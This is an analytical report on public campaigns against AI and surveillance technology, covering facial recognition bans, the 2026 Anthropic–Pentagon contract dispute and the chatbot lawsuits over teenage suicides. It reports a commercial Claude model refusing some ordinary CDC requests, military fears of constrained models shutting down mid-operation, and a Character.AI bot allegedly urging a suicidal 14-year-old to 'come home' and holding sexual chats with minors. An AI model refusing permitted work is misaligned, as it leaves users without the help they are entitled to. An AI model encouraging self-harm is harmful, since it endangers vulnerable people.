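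Amazon objected to the ACLU's use of the default 80 percent confidence threshold. *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (Route Fifty, 2018) quotes a spokesperson who called that threshold acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals". The company said it advised police to use at least 95 percent. A day later, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018) put the figure at 99 percent. Matt Wood, who ran the company's machine-learning business, added that police almost always used the software to narrow a field of candidates for humans to review. Amazon repeated the ACLU's test at 99 percent on a larger set of faces and found no false matches.

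Snow replied that the recommended setting had changed twice in 48 hours. In 2017, Amazon and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had published instructions for searching arrest photographs in this way, with a threshold of 85 percent. The sheriff's office was the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged. In early 2019, its spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." According to the Daily Herald, every search showed deputies five possible matches, even if the matches were weak, and did not show them the scores.

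Amazon was right that the 28 errors depended on the threshold setting, and a strict threshold would have removed most or all of them. But the ACLU had tested the product as Amazon supplied it, and the only police force known to use it applied it even more loosely. The force had a reason, since one of its slides showed a correct identification that scored 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have hidden. The sheriff's office said that investigators treated results as leads and could not act on a lead alone. That safeguard depends on officers doubting the software's results, and some later did not. By April 2026 the ACLU had counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests in which police had relied on facial recognition.

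The ACLU's test of Rekognition on members of Congress gave some of them a personal grievance. The ACLU reported that members demanded a meeting with Bezos. Rekognition mistook Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts for an arrested person, and two years later he sponsored a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition. Markey had worked on privacy law for decades, so the mistake may not be why he sponsored the bill. Congress has not passed it.

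### June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck, and protests spread across the country. On 8 June IBM's new chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020), Krishna also opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. On 10 June Amazon barred the police from using Rekognition, its facial recognition software, for a year and asked Congress for stronger regulation. On 11 June Microsoft repeated that it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights". *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020) quotes this statement and was published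 by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which was campaigning to ban the technology.

The most likely explanation combines the protests with the earlier research and advocacy. Amazon had rejected the same demand for two years, but the protests made any association with racist policing damaging within days. Because the protests were about police violence and not software, they do not explain the choice of product on their own. The earlier campaign had already identified a product that managers could drop and a reason for dropping it. House Democrats added pressure by introducing a police reform bill on the same Monday that IBM wrote to Congress.

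There is less evidence about IBM's and Amazon's motives than about Google's over Project Maven, where emails leaked. Krishna wrote that the fight against racism was as urgent as ever. Amazon's short announcement mentioned neither race nor errors, and presented the pause as time for Congress to write rules. Either company could have written its statement to suit public opinion at the time.

The companies gave up very little. Amazon's known police work was in Washington County and Orlando, and Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software* reports that Orlando had ended its pilot in June 2018. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reports that over 150 officers in the Washington County sheriff's office ran more than a thousand searches in a year, with dozens of arrests. But Amazon charged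 the ACLU $12.33 for uploading 25,000 photographs and searching for 535 people, so a thousand searches would have brought in a few tens of dollars at most. Microsoft was restating an existing policy. IBM left a business in which its product still had the widest accuracy gap between groups of the three products that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested.

Amazon did lose a possible future market, since it had hoped to sell the software to police across the country and had pitched it to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Nobody outside the company knows how much it expected to earn. In terms of the concession rule, the lost profit was small and probably far off, while refusing would have done immediate damage. The campaign was strong, but even a weak one could have won under those conditions.

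Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2020). Greer predicted that Amazon would spend the year improving its software's accuracy and then send lobbyists to press for rules that suited the industry.

### What lasted, and who sold instead

In May 2021 Amazon extended its one-year ban until further notice, according to *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Two years later a spokeswoman confirmed to Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, that the ban was still in force. Microsoft's policy also still barred state and local police. Amazon's ban covered only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, so the company could still put facial recognition into other products. In December 2025 Amazon's Ring brand added it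 to home doorbell cameras.

IBM gave up little when it left the facial recognition business in 2020, and it reinterpreted its promise once a large contract was available. In 2023 it signed a $69.8 million contract with the British government for a biometrics platform that would begin with fingerprints and later match faces for immigration officials and the police. IBM told Wilding that the system did not serve mass surveillance because it could not take in video, and that the company had promised only to stop selling general-purpose software. But the platform compares one face with a whole database, and in September 2020 IBM had described that kind of system as the most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. According to TechSpot, IBM's post about leaving the business seems to have disappeared from its website in early 2022.

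The 2020 announcements had little effect on police, because most forces bought from lesser-known firms, The Independent reported. These included NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which had built its database by copying billions of photographs from websites. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a search on a DataWorks Plus system. His was the first wrongful arrest based on facial recognition to become widely known, and it involved none of the companies that withdrew. When Amazon extended its ban, the ACLU (2021) welcomed the decision and asked governments to end police use "entirely, regardless which company is selling it".

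### City councils, and then reversals

In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to bar city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ordinance's stated reasons were that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to "live free of continuous government monitoring". Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland and Berkeley in California followed within months. Boston passed its own ban in June 2020, shortly after the companies' announcements. Portland, Oregon, went further that September and also barred private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public. Minneapolis, where George Floyd had died, passed a ban in February 2021.

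City councils were the easiest place for campaigners to win because a majority in a single chamber could pass an ordinance and councils already controlled police budgets. Campaigners could reuse a text from one city in the next, and the ACLU had a national programme for this, which pressed councils to require a public vote before the police acquired any surveillance technology. San Francisco's police were not using facial recognition when the city banned it, so the ban did not end any existing police use. The council had no authority over federal agencies at the airport and the port, and the ban did not apply to private companies.

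States also restricted facial recognition, though usually less than the cities did. California barred it on police body cameras for three years from 2020, and the legislature let the ban lapse. Vermont banned police use in 2020. In 2021, Maine limited police use to serious crimes and a few other purposes, and required police to run searches through state and federal agencies.

Amazon's and Microsoft's voluntary bans on facial recognition outlasted legal restrictions in New Orleans and Virginia, even though laws should be harder to undo than company promises. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, but in July 2022, with violent crime rising, its council voted to let police use it when investigating violent offences. In 2021, Virginia's legislature barred local police from using it without lawmakers' specific approval. The following year it voted to let them use it again from July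 2022.

This difference probably comes from who wanted the product. Police officers had little reason to press Amazon when other firms sold the same thing, and Amazon had little revenue to recover. In New Orleans, a legal ban took the tool away from every officer, so the police and the mayor still had reason to seek its return. Councils can also repeal a ban quickly, using the same simple procedure they used to pass it.

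Police could also get around a ban that was still in force. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, which had restricted the technology in 2020, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had for about two years received live alerts whenever a private camera network recognised a wanted person, although the city's rules did not allow this. The police chief suspended the alerts.

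### The European Union's limits

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has prohibited police since February 2025 from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other bodily features. The European Parliament had voted for a ban without exceptions in 2023, but national governments wanted some, and the final text has three. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack; and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

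Each use needs approval from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours, and they must stop and delete the results if the court or authority refuses. A country that wants to use the exceptions must pass its own law setting out the details, so it can keep the ban complete by not passing one. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras.

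The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. Police need authorisation in many cases to run a face from a recording against a database, but they may do so for far more crimes than the three exceptions cover. The American wrongful arrests generally involved this kind of search rather than live identification.

### Police and immigration officers in 2026

The United States still has no national law on police use of facial recognition. Markey, Senator Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley first proposed one in June 2020. Under their bill, federal agencies would have to stop using the technology at once, with no end date, and state and local police would have to adopt similar bans or lose money from a federal grant programme, according to Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020).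 Supporters reintroduced the bill in 2021, 2023 and September 2026. The latest version would require Congress to explicitly authorise any federal biometric system, according to Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026). The sponsors named in Mills's *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (2026) are all on the Democratic side, and the party does not control Congress.

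Meanwhile federal use has grown. In September 2025 Senators Markey, Wyden and Merkley asked ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify, an app its officers use to scan people's faces in the street (Office of Edward J. Markey, 2025). EPIC (2026) wrote in February that ICE and Customs and Border Protection had spent the past year using facial recognition to identify people and check their citizenship. ICE did not let people refuse scans and kept the data for 15 years. That month Markey, Jayapal and others introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would bar both agencies from using the technology, make them delete the data they had collected, and let individuals and state attorneys general sue (Office of Pramila Jayapal, 2026).

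Local councils remain active, with mixed results. In New York, a coalition of 27 organisations supports four state bills and two city bills, listed in Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. The bills cover landlords, schools and shops as well as the police, who ran more than 22,000 facial recognition searches between 2016 and 2019. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) reports that face and voice scans are appearing in the city's businesses and homes, and that advocates fear for immigrants in particular.

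In September 2026 a council committee on Maui, in Hawaii, voted seven to one to advance safeguards for licence-plate readers but postponed a bill on facial recognition, which the county's police had not yet deployed (Maui Now, *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill*, 2026). San Francisco's council had banned facial recognition under similar conditions in 2019. When police are not using the technology, a council can ban it with little disruption, but it can also easily postpone the decision.

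People whom police wrongly arrested have sued. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face search alone. The ACLU brought two more wrongful-arrest suits in 2026, in Maryland in April and in Florida in June, according to Mills.

### Biased, or illegitimate even when accurate

In an article on the congressional test, Snow made two arguments that campaigners often treated as one. Most of the article was about mistakes and the people they harmed. Snow also warned that an identification, "whether accurate or not", could lead to people losing their freedom, and that police could use the technology on protesters and worshippers. A better product would remove the mistakes, but the second argument is against giving police the power to identify anyone who walks past a camera, and a better product would increase that power.

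The argument about bias produced quicker results. Its remedies were specific and cheap: retraining the software, raising the threshold, publishing results for each group and adding a human check. Within a year of the first audit, Microsoft and Face++ had nearly closed the gap that Buolamwini and Gebru had found. But retraining required a wider range of faces. IBM gathered photographs from Flickr of people who had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset, so its attempt to reduce bias gave grounds for the other complaint.

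Improved accuracy also gave legislators a way to end a ban. Virginia's 2022 law lets police use only algorithms that have found at least 98 percent of true matches in a NIST test, with minimal differences by race, skin tone, ethnicity or sex. It also forbids live tracking and arrests based on a match alone. Anyone who had objected in 2020 only because the software misidentified Black people would have had trouble opposing the law. Greer had foreseen something like this but had expected Amazon, which stayed out, to benefit.

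In Britain, South Wales Police also paused live facial recognition, after the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that the force's use of it had breached privacy rights and equality law. The force later resumed using it. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the software and found no significant difference by sex or ethnicity at the thresholds police were using, which answered the equality complaint. The court's privacy objection was that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and resolving that required written policy rather than a more accurate algorithm.

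The argument about power supports a ban or a requirement for a court's permission, because passing an accuracy test would not answer it. Some of the harms it describes depend on the software working well. Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, has used facial recognition to turn lawyers away at the door, which was possible only because the system recognised them. An officer who uses an app to check a stranger's citizenship exercises the same kind of power even when the answer is correct.

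Campaigners won general bans with this argument mainly where the police rarely used the technology. Elsewhere, opponents of bans pointed to crime and often won exceptions, such as for violent offences in New Orleans and for terrorism and serious crime in the EU. Greater accuracy also strengthens their case, because the software then catches more of the people the police are looking for. It doesn't refute the argument about power, but a rise in crime can weaken public support for that argument.

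While the software was poor, campaigners seldom had to choose between arguing that it was biased and arguing that it threatened privacy, since both supported stopping its use. As it improved, the difference began to matter. The federal bill's sponsors still use both arguments. *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023), from Pramila Jayapal's office, cited threats to privacy and disproportionate harm to marginalised communities, and the senators objected in their letter about Mobile Fortify that such technology was often biased and inaccurate. By contrast, the headline on the February 2026 bill was about a "Rapidly Growing Surveillance State". San Diego's city council voted against its surveillance cameras in November 2026, according to McWhinney's *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams* (2026). Those cameras read licence plates, so evidence about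 skin tone and error rates did not directly apply to them.

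## Customers and rival companies: the Pentagon contracts of 2026

The little-known firms that kept selling face matching to the police after 2020 had no consumer business to lose. But when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned down the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI took its place. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had about 900 million weekly users, who could easily delete the app.

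One company's refusal has two opposite effects on its rivals. It leaves a contract for them to win, which raises F, the revenue a rival would forgo by refusing too. But it also raises C, the loss from customers who leave. If every AI company sells to the military on the same terms, a customer who objects has to give up chatbots altogether, but a single refusal gives that customer an alternative. The refusal also makes it harder for a rival to claim that no company could say no, and reporters start asking exactly what terms the rival accepted.

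### Two refusals and a deadline

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

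In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of them. On 9 January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, were exchanging draft clauses by email.

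Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. On weapons, he argued mainly that Claude could not yet make lethal decisions reliably, an objection that a more reliable model could remove. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. A better model would strengthen that objection, just as more accurate software strengthened the objection to giving police the power to identify anyone.

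On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions.

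Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

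### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI signed its own agreement that Friday, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic, according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI argued that its deal ruled out both uses that Anthropic had refused. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, its staff would stay involved, and existing law restricted the department. OpenAI also said it had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk.

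The published contract did not reassure critics, because it let the department use the system for "all lawful purposes". Some of OpenAI's own employees publicly questioned the deal. On 2 March the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced new clauses and admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the changes but not formally signed them.

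| Subject | As first published | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and oversight protocols | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, in line with existing surveillance law | No intentional use for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with the same laws |
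| Personal data bought from companies | No specific limit | The ban covers deliberate tracking with bought data |
| Military intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | No exclusion | The department "affirmed" that they will not use the service without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not direct them on its own where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Unchanged |

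The clause on bought data was the biggest change because it forbids something the law allows. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said that the first version had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new kinds of legal surveillance and that the update addressed them. He added that the public should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

Other readers thought the new language left most of the old loopholes open. An agency that collects foreigners' messages and sweeps up Americans' along with them might not count as surveilling Americans "intentionally". A court could also read "consistent with applicable laws" either as a limit the department accepts on top of the law or only as a promise to avoid what the law already forbids.

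The weapons clause is weaker still, because it depends partly on the department's own policy. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* pointed out that the department could change its policies. It also quoted Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, who blamed Congress for the dispute. Rozenshtein wrote that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if legislators had set rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

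The amendment did not satisfy Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work. She resigned days later, objecting that the company had not deliberated enough over surveillance and lethal autonomy.

### What customers did

In March 2026, news reports often repeated that uninstalls of ChatGPT had risen by 295 percent. The figure comes from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), by one of the firm's analysts, reports that this was the one-day rise in the United States from Friday 27 February to Saturday 28 February. The firm did not publish the number of uninstalls behind the percentage. From 28 February to 3 March, the daily rate averaged three times that of the previous 30 days.

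A large percentage rise in uninstalls can still mean that few users leave. If one user in 2,000 deletes the app on a normal day, four days at three times that rate would remove 0.6 percent of users instead of 0.2 percent. Sensor Tower's estimates of use are consistent with a loss of roughly this size. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13 percent on the Saturday, but weekends are often quieter, and the total was only 2 percent below that of the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3 percent on the Monday. People who uninstall the app can also keep paying for a subscription and use the website.

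Claude gained more visibly. Its American downloads rose by 37 percent on the Friday and 51 percent on the Saturday, when it became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and on 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. But Claude had already climbed from 124th on 28 January into the twenties by 22 February, before Hegseth's ultimatum. Earlier news of the dispute may explain part of that climb. Lee also mentions a new feature that made switching easier by letting people import a chatbot's memory of them into Claude.

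The boycott, which supporters called QuitGPT, weakened in April but did not end. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports, from Sensor Tower data, that uninstalls were 413 percent higher in March than a year before and 132 percent higher in April. Some of the increase would have happened without the boycott, because ChatGPT had more users than a year earlier. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026) gives Statcounter's figures for visits that reach websites through links in chatbots. Claude's share of those visits rose from 0.92 percent in January to 2.91 percent in March. It peaked at 3.6 percent in the third week of March and averaged 2.66 percent in April, so Claude kept most of its gain through April.

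ChatGPT's share on the same measure fell to 76.85 percent in April, a record low, but it had been losing market share long before the Pentagon deal. Fortune (2026) reported on 5 February that its share of chatbot app use had fallen from 69.1 percent to 45.3 percent in a year, mostly to the benefit of Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Later in 2026, The American Bazaar reported Sensor Tower counts of more than 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT and 245 million for Claude. The boycott gave Claude a lasting boost but did not stop ChatGPT from growing.

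OpenAI nevertheless changed its contract within three days, before anyone could know how long the anger would last. The contract was worth $200 million, according to the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026). A subscriber on the standard $20 monthly plan pays $240 a year, so losing about 830,000 subscribers for a year would have cancelled out the contract's revenue. That is fewer than one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users, though most weekly users pay nothing.

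OpenAI did not have to choose between the two, either. The Pentagon had already said it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, so the Pentagon could accept the new clauses without giving up anything it admitted to wanting. F was close to zero for this concession, and so was T, the cost of retaliation. The timing supports the view that public anger caused the change, but the influence of customers can't be separated from that of employees, who were objecting the same weekend.

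### The Pentagon's case, and the case against Anthropic

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government should decide how the military uses the AI it buys. Voters elect a president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set the limits. A company's executives answer to none of them. If suppliers could forbid lawful uses, the rules of war would vary from contract to contract. Hegseth called this an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His spokesman, Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, said the department would not let any company dictate how it made such decisions.

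The Pentagon held that existing law made the two refusals unnecessary. WFMD, an American radio station, quotes Parnell as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons "that operate without human involvement".

Pentagon officials also described practical dangers. Michael wrote that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He testified that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the red lines. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Officers who cannot predict whether a tool will work, or whether its maker will object, have good reason not to rely on it in their plans. In its briefs, the government cited a real case from 2025, when the commercial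 version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Anthropic replied that its two restrictions were only written terms and that it could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military had it. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier. In a later statement, Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and said its exceptions concerned only broad categories of use.

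Both sides' behaviour makes more sense if the law leaves gaps, such as the trade in personal data and the possibility that the Pentagon will rewrite its weapons policy. If the law already forbids both uses, Anthropic risked a great deal for clauses that would have changed little, and if the Pentagon wants neither use, it punished a supplier over restrictions that would not have limited it. Where the law leaves gaps, somebody other than Congress has to decide, and the dispute was over whether that should be the Pentagon alone.

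Not all of Anthropic's critics object to its views. Thayer, of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, granted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected that a supplier of vital systems had reserved control over lawful military uses, which leaves commanders uncertain. Someone who welcomes Anthropic's two limits might still worry about the precedent, since another company could use the same freedom to forbid something they support.

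Hegseth also accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael claimed that the company had used the talks for publicity. Anthropic did gain customers from the talks. The criticism became easier to make when a memo leaked in which Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He apologised for the memo in early March.

Both companies' surveillance clauses protect only Americans, and Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the biggest losers were "everyday people and civilians in conflict zones", TechRadar reported.

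### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the president's ban and the designation challenged in her court on 26 March. She wrote that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace". In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

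On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a fair process, and had broken the procurement law it relied on. Her reasoning drew on what officials did at the time, which she found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

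On 25 September the D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a national-security risk. The majority also accepted the Pentagon's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

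The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The law in Lin's case defines the risk as the possibility that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The D.C. Circuit applied a 2018 law on procurement security, and the majority treated weighing the risks of new technology as the Secretary's job. Anthropic complains that this lets him exclude any contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

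Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not answered by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, Lin had struck down the ban on use by civilian agencies and the order against contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, but the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work that feeds into them.

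The surviving label may have wider effects in practice. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a contractor with a large Pentagon business, dropping one AI tool is cheaper than checking where each employee uses it.

### Reward, punishment and the other labs

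Anthropic's stand brought it new customers and a government ban in the same weekend, because different people were responding to it. Individual users and engineers could reward the company by subscribing or applying for jobs. The government could punish it both as a customer and as an authority over other customers. A company that refuses a buyer ordinarily loses the contract, which in this case was worth up to $200 million. Hegseth's order went well beyond that by telling every military contractor to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Lin called this a secondary boycott, meaning a boycott of those who deal with the target.

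Anthropic said that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It was suing over the loss and had reason to estimate high, but even a fraction of that sum would be far more than the value of the lost contract. But Sensor Tower estimated that sales of Claude subscriptions through the app rose by 28 percent on the Friday and 25 percent on the Saturday, for a two-day rise of 60 percent from a small base.

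The strength of its model also gave Anthropic some protection. By mid-April, the government that had called it a risk was discussing with it how to use Mythos. Few other models could match Mythos, so officials could not easily do without it, and this limited how far they could punish the company. A company with an ordinary product would have had only its new subscribers to offset the ban.

Fear of the designation does not explain why rivals were willing to sell in the first place, since Hegseth had said before the deadline that other vendors had never objected. But the designation made it riskier for them to change their minds. OpenAI opposed it while keeping its own contract. The OpenAI and Google employees who signed the brief for Anthropic did so in their personal capacities, and neither company refused the Pentagon anything. The trade group CCIA, which represents large technology companies,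 also backed Anthropic in court and voiced concern about the September ruling.

Anthropic's two refusals shaped the contracts that OpenAI and Google signed. Both contracts deal with surveillance and autonomous weapons, but neither company insisted on a limit the way Anthropic had. Google, which accepted its contract in April, also faced less pressure from customers than OpenAI had. The surge of users to Claude had been cooling for a month by then, and Gemini's share of chatbot referrals reached a record 9 percent in April. Some of the people who had left ChatGPT over its Pentagon contract may have been using Gemini.

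## Named victims: chatbots, children and sexual deepfakes

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian who had talked to ChatGPT about killing himself. OpenAI promised the same day to do better. The Raines could name a victim, unlike the customers who left ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract.

A named victim gives a campaign a plaintiff, because American courts mostly turn away people who only fear an injury. If the family can also name the product, it has a defendant, and the chat logs become evidence that reporters can quote. For the company, this raises G, the expected loss from lawsuits and new laws, and usually C, the loss of customers. Legislators respond more to the family's testimony. A lobbyist can dispute a bill's wording, but few would want to defend the product after a bereaved mother has testified. The usual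 counter-framings, such as national security, are also hard to apply to a chatbot's sexual conversations with a 14-year-old.

A named victim is not enough on its own. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search, also had a strong case, but his settlement bound the police and not the firm that made the software. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 campaigns against AI systems and found that outcomes depended partly on whether people could see the harm and trace it to someone. The sample was chosen from well-documented cases, so it doesn't show how often campaigns with a named victim succeed.

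Psychologists have a simpler explanation, that people care more about one person than about many. In an experiment published in 2007 by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, gave an average of $2.38 out of $5, while people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. But a larger replication in 2023 found no such difference, so sympathy for a named victim may matter less than the lawsuit that comes with the case.

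The Raine case did draw public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about human extinction and rose when news of AI-related suicides spread in late August 2025. Searches measure curiosity, though, which may not lead people to write to their legislators.

### Two deaths and what the companies changed

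Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that the app's design was addictive and that the bot had urged him to "come home" seconds before he died. On the day she sued, Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors having sexual conversations with its bots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

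In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling made similar lawsuits a greater threat to chatbot companies. Character.AI still let teenagers chat with its bots for another five months, so the lawsuits alone had not been enough to make it stop.

Political pressure grew that autumn. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots. Days later Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee. On 28 October Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors, and the next day Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports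 that the company set a deadline of 25 November. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the change affected about a tenth of the app's 20 million users.

Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports, regulators' questions, and feedback from safety experts and parents. Futurism noted that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. The omission of the lawsuits reveals little about the company's motives, because a defendant has good reason not to tell a jury that a lawsuit made it fix its product. The timing suggests that the prospect of a law influenced the company more than the pending cases did. Garcia's testimony had helped to create that prospect, so the moral framing probably affected the decision through the senators. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to the company, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families,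 so no jury ruled on whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

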